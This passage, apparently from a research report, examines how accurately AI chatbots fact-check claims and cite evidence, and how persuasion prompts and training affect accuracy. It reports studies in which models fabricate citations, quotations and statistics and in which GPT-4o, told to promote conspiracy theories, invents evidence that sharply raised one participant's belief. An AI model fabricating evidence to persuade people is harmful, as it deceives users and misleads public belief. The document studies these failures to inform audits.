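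In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied automated fact-checking in everyday use. They collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that X users had sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. According to Indicator, the most common message Grok received in its first six months on X was a question about whether a post was true.

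Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so Grok fell 9.5 percentage points short of a second professional and Perplexity 6.3. These gaps are much smaller than one would infer from the chatbots' percentages alone. The posts were probably also harder to rate than most claims in a debunking dialogue, because people tend to ask about posts they already doubt.

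Renault and colleagues also found that versions of Grok they accessed through its API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public chatbot on X did. Auditors therefore need to report the exact version, prompt, search settings and dates, not just a name like "Grok" or "GPT-4o", and to repeat the validation when any of these changes. A newer model may well be a better checker, but auditors still need to test it on a sample of claims that people have rated, whatever its developer's reputation.

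Language models have particular trouble checking breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's mistakes in the first days of that war. Its example is an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, which had more than 6.8 million views on X. In the first hours of an event, a checker may find little online except the rumours it is supposed to check. An audit of dialogues about a recent shooting should therefore rate the claims again some months later.

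### When the chatbot and the checker make the same mistake

Different language models learn from much of the same text. If a wrong figure about the Kennedy assassination appears on thousands of web pages, a debunking chatbot may repeat it, and a second model checking the claim from its own knowledge may accept it. Two models can therefore agree on a falsehood more often than two people who researched it separately.

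In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, versions of GPT-4o wrote all the messages in the validation sample, extracted the claims and rated them. A checker biased towards models similar to itself would overstate GPT-4o's accuracy. The August 2024 version was rated the most accurate of the four models in the third experiment. But the March 2025 version's share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower, so such a bias can't explain the whole ranking.

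The researchers pointed out this kind of problem in another part of the study, where they had GPT-4o grade how closely the chatbots followed their instructions. They had no human ratings to compare with its grades, so they warned of "a degree of circularity" and advised readers to treat those estimates with caution.

Web search makes a checker less dependent on what it learned in training, but it also exposes the checker to errors on the web. The earlier finding about people who look up false headlines probably applies to models too. A checker that searches for an obscure detail from a conspiracy theory may find it mainly on sites run by believers, and those sites may agree only because they copied the same source.

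Models also misreport good sources. The German broadcaster DW describes a BBC study from February 2025 in which ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news using BBC articles. The BBC found "significant inaccuracies" in the answers. An auditor should therefore open the pages the checker cites for a random sample of claims, including claims it rated true.

Using a second checker from another company helps, particularly if people then review the claims on which the two disagree. It won't catch every shared error, because the two models probably rely on many of the same pages. The human fact-checkers in a validation sample also need to look up claims without asking a chatbot. Otherwise they may repeat the checker's errors, and their agreement with it will be very weak evidence that it is accurate.

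### Political bias

A checker may also make more mistakes about one political side than the other. For example, if 3% of the claims on each side are false, a checker might catch 80% of them but also wrongly flag 2% of the true claims on one side and 5% on the other. It would then flag about 4% of the first side's claims and 7% of the second's. A reader would conclude that the second side is much less accurate, even though the whole difference comes from the checker's errors.

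In the study by Lin and colleagues, chatbots arguing for Trump made more inaccurate statements than those arguing for Harris. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai wrote that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". A language model checking these statements could have similar imbalances, which could affect the comparison between the two sides. To find out, auditors would have to compare its ratings with human ratings separately for each side.

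Renault and colleagues also found that chatbots were more likely to rate posts on X as inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts. Earlier studies had found the same pattern with professional fact-checkers and groups of laypeople. The agreement with laypeople makes a bias specific to language models less likely, but all three groups of raters could still be biased if they rely on the same slanted sources.

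Something similar could happen in studies of conspiracy theories. A checker may mark down any claim that usually appears in arguments that the moon landings were a hoax. The American flag does seem to wave in some of the footage, but the checker might rate that observation as if it were the false claim that the landings were faked. The promoting condition would then look less accurate than it was. A validation sample should therefore include enough claims from both debunking and promoting conversations to calculate sensitivity and specificity for each.

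### Showing the verdicts to readers

A checker's verdicts could also go directly to the public. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested this in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), with 2,159 Americans and 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had identified 18 of the 20 false headlines as false.

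One group saw ChatGPT's verdict under every headline, and another could click to reveal it. A third group saw fact-checks by people, and a control group saw no fact-checks. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that participants believed (or would share) minus the share of false ones. The table shows how each group's discernment differed from the control group's, in percentage points.

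| What participants saw | Discernment in belief | Discernment in sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks by people | +18.1 | +9.0 |
| ChatGPT's verdict under every headline | −4.5 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT's verdict after a click | −0.3 | −0.7 |

Only the fact-checks by people had a statistically significant effect. They raised belief in true headlines by 15.6 points but hardly changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT could give little help of this kind because it confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines. It labeled four as false and gave uncertain answers about the other 13.

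Its mistakes also affected what people believed. Participants who saw its verdicts were 12.8 points less likely than the control group to believe the true headlines it had called false. They were 9.1 points more likely to believe the false headlines it was unsure about, perhaps because they expected it to reject anything false.

The 90% figure is a poor measure of ChatGPT's usefulness because it covers only the false headlines. ChatGPT also labeled a fifth of the true headlines as false. If a checker with those two rates checked a set of claims of which 2.6% were false, only about 11% of the claims it flagged as false would actually be false.

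The comparison with human fact-checks wasn't entirely fair, since DeVerna and colleagues told participants when a verdict came from ChatGPT but didn't tell the other group that people had written theirs. Distrust of AI may explain some of the gap. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and it often replied that it had no information about whether an event had happened. A model that can search the web should say this less often.

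Later evidence is more encouraging. In an experiment reported in *@Grok Is This True?*, fact-checks by language models improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when participants knew which model had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok, though not to Perplexity. On X, Republicans were also much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for fact-checks, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. People may end up choosing fact-checkers along partisan lines, as many do with news channels.

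Adding live warnings to a debunking dialogue would be easy but could do more harm than good. With the checker from the worked example, 58% of the warnings would appear next to true claims, and the headline experiment suggests that readers would believe those claims less. A believer would also have a new reason to dismiss the rest of the conversation.

The checker would probably work better if it ran before the reply reached the reader and the chatbot dropped any flagged claim. In the example, this would cut the error rate from 2.6% to about 0.5%. It would also remove 292 true claims out of every 10,000, but a chatbot that makes dozens of claims per conversation can easily do without them.

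## Invented citations, quotations and statistics

False claims that look like evidence can be hard for an automated checker to catch. A believer can easily dismiss a bare statement that the Harrow Bridge fell because of corrosion, but the same statement looks as if someone has already checked it when it comes with an agency's name, a quotation and a percentage. The table uses the imaginary bridge again to show five ways such evidence can be false.

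| Kind of false evidence | What the chatbot writes | What a checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | A 2020 study by the Cable Safety Institute blamed corrosion | No such study exists |
| Misattribution | The National Bridge Office's report blamed corrosion | The report exists but names no cause |
| Altered quotation | The report called the cable "unsafe" | The report called it "potentially unsafe" |
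| Invented number | Corrosion had removed 37% of the steel | Nobody measured the loss |
| Misplaced number | Corrosion had removed 40% of the steel | The 40% belongs to another bridge |

A misplaced number is a real figure attached to the wrong object, group or year. Auditors should count the five kinds separately, because a remedy that prevents fabricated citations may do nothing about misplaced numbers.

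### How a model produces false evidence

A language model writes false evidence the same way it writes true evidence, by choosing a probable next piece of text. References are easy to generate this way because they have a fixed layout. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how models combine real authors' names, plausible titles and prestigious venues into references to papers that don't exist.

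Models tend to make these errors where their training text probably helps least. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined answers that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it. The journal was right in 97.1% of these answers and the year in 95.8%, but the list of authors was right in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the models had typically given the correct first author and invented the others.

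A model can attribute a claim to a source that is only loosely associated with it. The name of a famous report appears in thousands of texts about an event, so a model is likely to write it after "according to", whatever claim follows. Models misquote when they write words close to the original instead of copying it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models extracts from medical guidelines and told them to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the researchers' check, but 31% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 failed.

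Almost any number fits grammatically before a percent sign, so grammar doesn't rule out wrong ones. *Benford's Curse* (2025) cites earlier work in which models did better on numerical tasks when the numbers were common in their training text. Further training can make models invent numbers much more often. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), the rate of invented money amounts rose from 5.4% in the original model to between 82.5% and 90.8% after training on financial material. When a model reproduces a figure correctly but attaches the wrong label, the figure probably comes from text that gives numbers for several groups or years close together.

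### Why a precise figure is slow to check

Xu and colleagues' study shows that checking references takes much more work than generating them. The researchers requested 375,440 references from 13 models for about $800, or a fifth of a cent each. In another part of the study, 16 research assistants spent about a month checking 2,530 suspicious references from published papers and found that 739 were invalid.

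Statistics are often harder to check than references, which at least have a title to look up. A chatbot can write a figure like 37% in a few characters, but a fact-checker has to work out who could have measured it before searching for the source. If the search finds nothing, the number may be invented or may come from a document that isn't online.

This may be why researchers have measured fabricated references far more often than invented statistics. The rates below therefore mostly measure fabricated citations, and a chatbot that rarely fabricates citations may still invent the statistics that accompany them.

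### How often it happens

Two more studies tested models that could search the web. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked whether the web addresses that models cited had ever existed. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked whether the cited pages supported the text. The table compares both studies with the three already introduced.

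| Study | Models and task | Web search | What counted as an error | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models listing computer science papers | In some runs | Researchers could not find the paper | 14–95% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models supplying a missing biomedical reference | No | Researchers could not find the paper | 10–98% |
| Rao and colleagues | 10 models answering research questions | Yes | Dead link with no archived copy | 3–13% |
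| Onweller and colleagues | 11 leading models writing research reports | Yes | Page did not clearly support the text | 23–61% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 models answering medical questions | No, but given guidelines | Claim lacked an exact, fully supporting quotation | 22–87% |

Some of these results look worse than older ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts an early study in which 18% of GPT-4's citations and 55% of GPT-3.5's did not exist. GPT-5 invented 51% of its references in Xu and colleagues' test, which asked for up to 30 papers at a time in each of 40 fields, some of them narrow. A different task can easily change the rate by more than a new model does, so the GPT-5 result doesn't mean models have got worse.

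Newer models seem to do better than older ones when tested together. Topaz and colleagues couldn't find the papers named in 55.4% of all answers, compared with 35.3% of answers from the five models released in 2026. Those five gave a fully correct reference only 31.8% of the time. The larger change since 2023 is that many chatbots now search the web, so readers are more likely to be given a real page that doesn't support the claim.

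Language models invent references more often on obscure subjects. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders such as body dysmorphic disorder. In Xu and colleagues' test, the share of invalid references rose from 28% for papers dated 2000 to 99% for papers dated 2025, partly because the models' training data contained few or no papers from the most recent months.

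Fabricated references also get past authors and editors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in scientific papers against large databases and measured how much the number without a match had risen since chatbots became common. They estimated that four archives of papers would gain 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. By August of that year, these made up about 0.2% to 0.4% of references in three of the archives and 1.9% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. In biology preprints that were later published, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

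A working link is weak evidence that a claim is right. For Onweller and colleagues' leading models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, yet the page supported the text only 39% to 77% of the time. The support figures may be too low, because the language model that did the judging failed any claim that the page didn't mention. The researchers also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the unlinked sentences before it, though it may not have been meant to cover them all. Results from other tests vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across AI search engines and research tools, while Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports a study in which about one claim in nine lacked support from its sources.

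News is a closer match for recent conspiracy theories. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant sourcing problems, which include missing as well as false attributions, in 31% of answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the other assistants. There has been some progress. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the BBC found significant problems of any kind in 51% of answers in its February 2025 study and 37% in the later one.

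In a smaller test, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots every day for a month for the main news in Québec, with a link for each story, and allowed them to search. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* (2026) reports that 311 of the 839 links led to an actual article, and only 142, about one in six of the total, led to one that matched the chatbot's summary. This was one person's test on regional news, and some of the failures were incomplete links rather than invented ones.

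### Four checks, in order

A fact-checker can examine a piece of evidence by asking, in order, whether the source exists, whether it contains the statement, whether the statement means the same thing in context, and whether the source is reliable. This order saves time because there is no point in judging the reliability of a source that does not exist.

Suppose a believer asks for proof of the corrosion. The chatbot replies that the National Bridge Office's final report of 2020 found that "corrosion had removed 40% of the steel" in the north cable, and adds a link. The link is dead, but the source may still exist because agencies move their pages. The fact-checker tries the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and then the agency's catalogue. The catalogue lists a final report from 2021, so the report is real but the chatbot got the year wrong.

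Next, the fact-checker searches the report for the statement, using the number and a few distinctive words. Page 61 reads "corrosion had removed up to 40% of the steel at the worst point". The chatbot dropped "up to" and "at the worst point", so this is an altered quotation. If the 40% figure had not been in the report, the fact-checker would have recorded a misattribution and looked for the figure elsewhere, since a claim can be true even when its citation is wrong.

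To check the context, the fact-checker reads the surrounding pages and finds that the cable had lost under 10% of its steel along most of its length. The chatbot's version misleadingly suggests that the cable had rusted evenly. The argument may still hold, though, because a cable breaks at its weakest point. The fact-checker should record that in the audit too, so that readers don't take a careless quotation as disproof of the whole explanation.

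A source's reliability depends on how it knows what it reports. The agency is more credible because it measured the cable itself and published its readings. The city's engineers helped, but any wish to protect the city would have given them little reason to exaggerate the damage, since a badly corroded cable makes the city look negligent. An independent laboratory's results would strengthen the finding, especially for someone who thinks the agency is part of the plot.

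Chatbots rarely help readers with the last question. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit by NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings for news sources. Of 168 election answers from seven chatbots, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. All of those citations could have passed the first three checks.

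### What a persuasive dialogue adds

In the tests above, people mostly wanted information, but a debunking chatbot has instructions to change someone's mind. A believer may raise a dozen objections, some about details that hardly anyone has written about. If the chatbot admitted that it had no answer, it would leave the objection unanswered, so the instruction to persuade favours a reply that sounds like an answer.

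Nobody appears to have measured how much this pressure raises the rate of false evidence in debunking dialogues. Topaz and colleagues' test gives indirect evidence. In 50 of their 69 passages, the reference they had removed was itself fake, so there may have been no obvious right answer. Yet 24 of the 26 models declined to give a reference less than 3% of the time. A model is in a similar position when a believer demands the document that disproves a theory.

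Debunking dialogues also give the reader fewer sources to check. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 Turbo had no web access, so it could not look up pages to link to. Many statistics in conversation come with no source, and someone must find a possible one before the four checks can begin.

If a chatbot promotes a conspiracy theory and cites a document that nobody can find, a believer may take the document's absence as evidence of a cover-up.

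Costello and colleagues published an extreme example from the promoting condition of their 2026 study. The participant was unsure about the theory that the government controls people's behaviour with chemtrails, chemicals supposedly sprayed from aircraft, and rated it 49 out of 100. The researchers had instructed standard GPT-4o to argue for the theory and allowed it to invent evidence. It endorsed the theory and supplied fabricated evidence, and the study's automated fact-check rated each fabricated claim false. The participant was tentatively worried at first, but during the conversation began calling for people to stand up to those in power, and then rated the theory 99.

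Afterwards a second GPT-4o conversation rebutted the false claims, and the rating fell to 10. The same model could produce the false evidence and argue against it, so a lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain the fabrication. But unlike ordinary users, the model in the second conversation had the full transcript, including the instructions to mislead, and the researchers had told it to look for false claims.

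The participant's 50-point rise was much larger than the average rise of 11.9 points in that experiment's promoting condition. A single case also can't show how much of the rise came from the fabricated evidence rather than the rest of the conversation. The fact-check's scores don't distinguish between kinds of false evidence, so an invented document and a misreported real one can both score near zero.

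Participants in that experiment had little time to check GPT-4o's claims. The model wrote about 1,250 words per conversation, which would take five minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the median conversation lasted 5.7 minutes.

### What the remedies fix

Developers can let the model retrieve documents, require it to give links or quotations, check the links automatically, or train it to abstain when it has no reliable source.

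Retrieval should help most with fabricated citations, because the model can copy a title or address instead of composing one, but the measured benefit is less clear. Xu and colleagues found no consistent improvement across models when they turned on web search and instructed the models to reason step by step. The models Rao and colleagues tested could all search, yet 3% to 13% of their links had probably never existed. For four OpenAI models, none of the dead links had an archived copy, which suggests that the models were composing addresses rather than copying them. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database can also garble a record while processing it. Software that inserts the complete record directly would avoid this.

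More searching can make citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and similar steps from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's claims that the cited pages supported fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. More than 92% of the links worked at every limit, so checking only the links would not have revealed the decline. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts from too many pages. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), the share of cited claims that the sources supported rose from 45% to 58% when a small model saw more of each source. A debunking chatbot may therefore do better with longer extracts from a few good documents. It could still misattribute claims, misplace numbers or accurately summarize an unreliable page.

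Requiring quotations gives readers something they can check immediately. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 11 of the 14 models supplied exact quotations for over 90% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. Most of the shortfall came from quoting too little. When the researchers searched the same guidelines for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. The requirement mainly prevents altered quotations, if software compares each one with the source. It doesn't catch quotations taken out of context, because the model that judged support saw the quotations without the surrounding text.

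Automatic link checking has the clearest measured effect. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each address and looks for an archived copy, and let them correct their answers. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By another count in the paper, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links were still probably invented. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

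Link checking catches only sources that don't exist, and only when the chatbot gives a link. It can't check an agency's name or a percentage given without one. Asking another language model whether a reference looks real works poorly. In Xu and colleagues' test, 13 models with web search turned on judged 100 references and were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. The references may have been unusually hard, since they came from the archive that the team had checked by hand. Still, the team's software, which looks up titles in databases, was far more accurate. When the researchers checked 800 of its verdicts by hand, only eight were wrong.

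Abstention reduces the number of fabricated citations that reach a reader, but it doesn't necessarily make the citations a model does give more trustworthy. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of Topaz and colleagues' requests and had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all responses. Among the requests it answered, the rate was 21.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined fewer than 3% of requests and fabricated 13.0%. The comparison isn't exact, because Opus 4.8 may have answered a different mix of requests, but it evidently still fabricated many citations when it did answer. Abstention also can't prevent errors that a model makes without showing uncertainty, such as attaching a familiar figure to the wrong year.

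Refusing to answer may be less of a problem in a debunking dialogue than in a reference list. A chatbot that can't source the 40% figure could leave it out and, if it has a source for this, say that investigators found serious corrosion. In *Just the Facts*, conversations with a larger share of specific factual claims did not clearly reduce belief more, so a chatbot might drop its unsupported figures without becoming much less persuasive.

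## How accuracy changes with the model, its instructions and its training

A chatbot is less likely to leave out unsupported figures if its instructions or training push it to supply more figures. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of this pressure in three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. In the experiments, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK, arguing in each conversation for a position the researchers had chosen. The researchers' automated checker gave the models' 466,769 claims an average accuracy score of 77 out of 100, and 81% of the claims scored above 50, the threshold for being rated accurate.

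These averages cover models small enough to run on a laptop and some of the largest available at the time, trained in several ways and given eight different prompts. Any one combination of model, training and prompt could be much more or less accurate than the average.

### Asking for more facts

The simplest of the eight prompts told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to use stories, appeal to moral values or draw out the participant's views before arguing. The information prompt, which told it to present lots of high-quality facts and evidence, worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the simplest prompt.

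The information prompt also made the most persuasive models less accurate, even though it asked for high-quality facts. The table gives the share of claims that the checker rated accurate.

| Model | Information prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The number of inaccurate claims rose more steeply than these percentages suggest, because the models also made more claims. Under the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and fewer than ten under the other prompts. So participants each read nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two. They also read at least twice as many accurate ones, which may be why the prompt worked so well.

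Hackenburg and colleagues did not test why accuracy fell. A model that has to give 25 facts about a housing policy will probably use the well-known ones first and then turn to details that appear in few documents, which it is more likely to hallucinate. Part of the drop may also come from the checking, because figures are easier to mark as wrong than vague remarks.

### Training a model to persuade

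The researchers also used two methods to train models specifically for persuasion. In the first, they trained a model further to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the second, they used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, a separate model that predicts how far a reply will move someone's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

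With two of Meta's open Llama models, the reward model raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. It was trained to predict changes of opinion, a task that did not penalize false claims. Training by imitation raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points but had no clear effect on persuasion.

Accuracy fell further when several of these methods were combined. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of AI model, prompt and training. The chatbots averaged 22.1 claims per conversation in this group, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

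Developers' own training can have a similar effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. The researchers believe that the two versions are the same size and differ only in their later training. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about that training to show which part made the difference, or whether persuasion was one of its aims.

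More persuasive models were not always less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy therefore seems to come from particular ways of making a model persuasive. Moving a debunking chatbot to a larger model may make it more persuasive without reducing its accuracy, but rewarding it for every mind it changes will probably make it less accurate.

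The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5 is harder to interpret because GPT-4.5's accuracy differed by around 12 points between two experiments in the same study. In the second experiment, the checker rated more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims inaccurate, about as many as for a small Llama model and about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released over two years earlier. In the third experiment (see the table), GPT-4.5's accuracy averaged about 81% across all eight prompts, close to the roughly 82% that the 13-point gap implies for GPT-3.5 in the second. The second experiment still shows that a newer and larger model can be less accurate than an old one, but the exact size of the gap means little.

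### Do false claims persuade, or just come along?

The researchers randomly assigned participants to models, prompts and training methods, so the information prompt caused both the rise in persuasion and the fall in accuracy. The false claims could be a by-product rather than the reason people were persuaded, if people respond to the amount of evidence and a model that supplies more of it makes more mistakes.

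To separate these explanations, Hackenburg and colleagues told one large Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary information prompt, and its persuasiveness fell by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. Across all the conditions in each experiment, those with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims.

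Both results favour the by-product explanation, but only weakly. An extra 2.5 inaccurate claims per hundred is a tiny change, and the model may have ignored most of the instruction. The second comparison depends on separating two numbers that tend to rise together. The topics also matter, because a model arguing for or against most housing or tax policies has plenty of true claims to use and gains little by inventing more. A model arguing that the moon landings were faked has far fewer true claims to choose from.

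### Why claims for right-leaning candidates were less accurate

Lin and colleagues varied the candidate but kept the instructions the same in their election experiments. American participants discussed the 2024 election with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

In their summary of the research, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that most of the chatbots' statements were accurate, but those supporting right-leaning candidates were substantially less accurate in all three countries and across language models. Participants' choice of topics can't easily explain this difference, because they picked the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them before the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's side. Both sides should therefore have faced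 much the same mix of topics.

A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* asked whether some models were more prone to misinformation than others. In the published reviews, the researchers replied that they had compared opening replies from 12 models. Overall accuracy varied a lot, but the models were consistently less accurate when arguing for Trump, so a fault in one company's model is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the comparison covered only opening replies, so it doesn't show whether the gap widens as a conversation goes on.

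Vargiu and Nai, who also refereed the paper, point to imbalances in the information available to the models. If the available arguments for one candidate contain more false statements, a model will probably repeat more of them, even with identical instructions.

The other main explanation is that the checker applied a stricter standard to one side. In reply to another referee, the researchers gave two examples that show how much judgement the ratings involved. In one, a chatbot argued that Trump's tax reforms and focus on jobs led to substantial growth and demonstrated his competence. Perplexity, the checker, rated this inaccurate because it was a biased selection of facts and ignored growth that had begun under Obama. In the other, a chatbot praised Harris's "unwavering" commitment to several causes, and Perplexity rated this inaccurate because she had changed her position on some of them.

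The first is mostly a complaint about what the chatbot left out, while the second is a fairly ordinary factual error. A human fact-checker might have rated the growth figures in the first true and set aside the conclusion about competence. If Perplexity penalized omissions more often on one side, the gap would partly reflect how it judged arguments. According to the published reviews, the researchers also had politically balanced human coders check claims, and Costello and colleagues cite the study as evidence that Perplexity agrees closely with fact-checkers. That agreement makes a large bias less likely, but it doesn't rule out a difference between the two sides.

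The chatbots' instructions were also weaker than some accounts suggest. Vargiu and Nai write that the inaccuracies appeared "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". However, the researchers first wrote that the prompt told the models to be accurate, then changed this during the review to "fact-based", which they called more precise. A model can follow an instruction to be fact-based by making many factual claims, as under the information prompt, without being careful about whether they are true.

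The pro-Trump chatbot was less accurate than the pro-Harris one but no more persuasive. According to the supplement by Lin and colleagues, it raised the share of participants who would vote for its candidate by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the pro-Harris chatbot. Conversations about policy were also more accurate and more persuasive than those about personal qualities. This again suggests that persuasion doesn't depend on false claims, but the researchers did not vary accuracy directly, and they left a referee's proposal to do so for future work.

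### The same model on both sides of a conspiracy theory

In their 2026 study, Costello and colleagues varied which side the model argued, whether it had safeguards, and what it was told about truth. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. Both versions were allowed to invent evidence. The third experiment used standard GPT-4o with a truth constraint, an instruction to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments.

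The table gives the results of the automated fact-check for only the specific, checkable claims that supported the model's assigned side. A claim counted as false if it scored below 40.

| Version of GPT-4o | Could it invent evidence? | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking | Average score when promoting | Average score when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | Yes | 26.5% | 11.8% | 65.0 | 77.2 |
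| Standard | Yes | 22.8% | 4.5% | 67.5 | 87.0 |
| Standard, truth constraint | No | 5.9% | 4.0% | 85.6 | 89.9 |

The middle row shows the effect of purpose most clearly. The promoting and debunking prompts were identical except for the side they told the model to take, yet the share of false claims was five times as high when GPT-4o argued for the theory. A developer could take a model with excellent results in a debunking audit, reverse its goal and get a chatbot that misinforms people in every conversation, a risk the audit would not reveal.

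Part of the gap comes from the task itself. The figures include claims that assert the theory as well as claims offered as evidence for it, and the same checker rated 91% of the participants' theories false. A model defending a theory will therefore usually make a false claim just by stating it. When the model debunks the theory, the corresponding statement is usually true. The table doesn't separate these assertions from invented evidence, so the difference in fabrication alone may be smaller than fivefold.

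Removing the safeguards only slightly raised the share of false claims when the model promoted the theories, from 22.8% to 26.5%. Standard GPT-4o already tried to promote them in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the version without safeguards. The share of false claims in debunking rose more, from 4.5% to 11.8%. The altered model may have invented evidence more freely because it was permitted to, or the alteration may have made it less accurate in general. Either way, training that seems unrelated to debunking can more than double a debunking chatbot's error rate.

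Debunking lowered participants' belief by 12.1 points with the altered model and by 12.9 with the standard one. A developer who tracked only changes in belief would have had no reason to suspect that one model was much less accurate.

### What the truth constraint changed

The truth constraint was an instruction that GPT-4o "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments" and should aim for factual accuracy as well as successful persuasion. In the promoting condition, it cut the share of false claims from 22.8% to 5.9%. Without the constraint, the model evidently made most of its false claims despite having the information needed to avoid them.

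Costello and colleagues' new prompt asked for accuracy and also dropped the permission to invent evidence, and the second change might have achieved much of the improvement by itself. This matters for debunking chatbots because the 2024 prompt neither permitted invention nor asked for accuracy, and none of the three experiments tested a prompt like that. Participants in the third experiment, whom the researchers recruited separately, were also about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. These differences could have affected which theories came up, but they are unlikely to explain such a large fall in false claims.

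For debunking, instructing the model to be truthful made little difference. The share of false claims fell from 4.5% to 4.0%, and the average score rose by about three points. Standard GPT-4o was allowed to lie but seldom needed to when most of the evidence was on its side, so there was less deliberate fabrication to remove. The instruction also can't correct a mistake that the model treats as fact. The instruction is still worth including, because the constrained model remained persuasive, lowering belief by 11.0 points, which was not significantly different from the earlier experiments.

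The effect of promotion shrank much more, from an average rise in belief of 11.9 points to 4.6. In about 15% of conversations, GPT-4o did not really argue for the theory. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model had often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in such conversations. Where the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as when it was allowed to lie, and it relied mainly on true claims.

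This result seems to conflict with the finding that fabrication added nothing in the political experiments. The most likely reason is that a defensible policy has enough true evidence to support a good case without false claims, whereas an advocate for a false conspiracy theory loses some of the best material by dropping them. A model told to be truthful may also hedge more or argue with less confidence, which could explain the result too. Debunking chatbots usually argue against false theories, so most should be able to make their case without invented evidence.

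### Four newer models with the same permission

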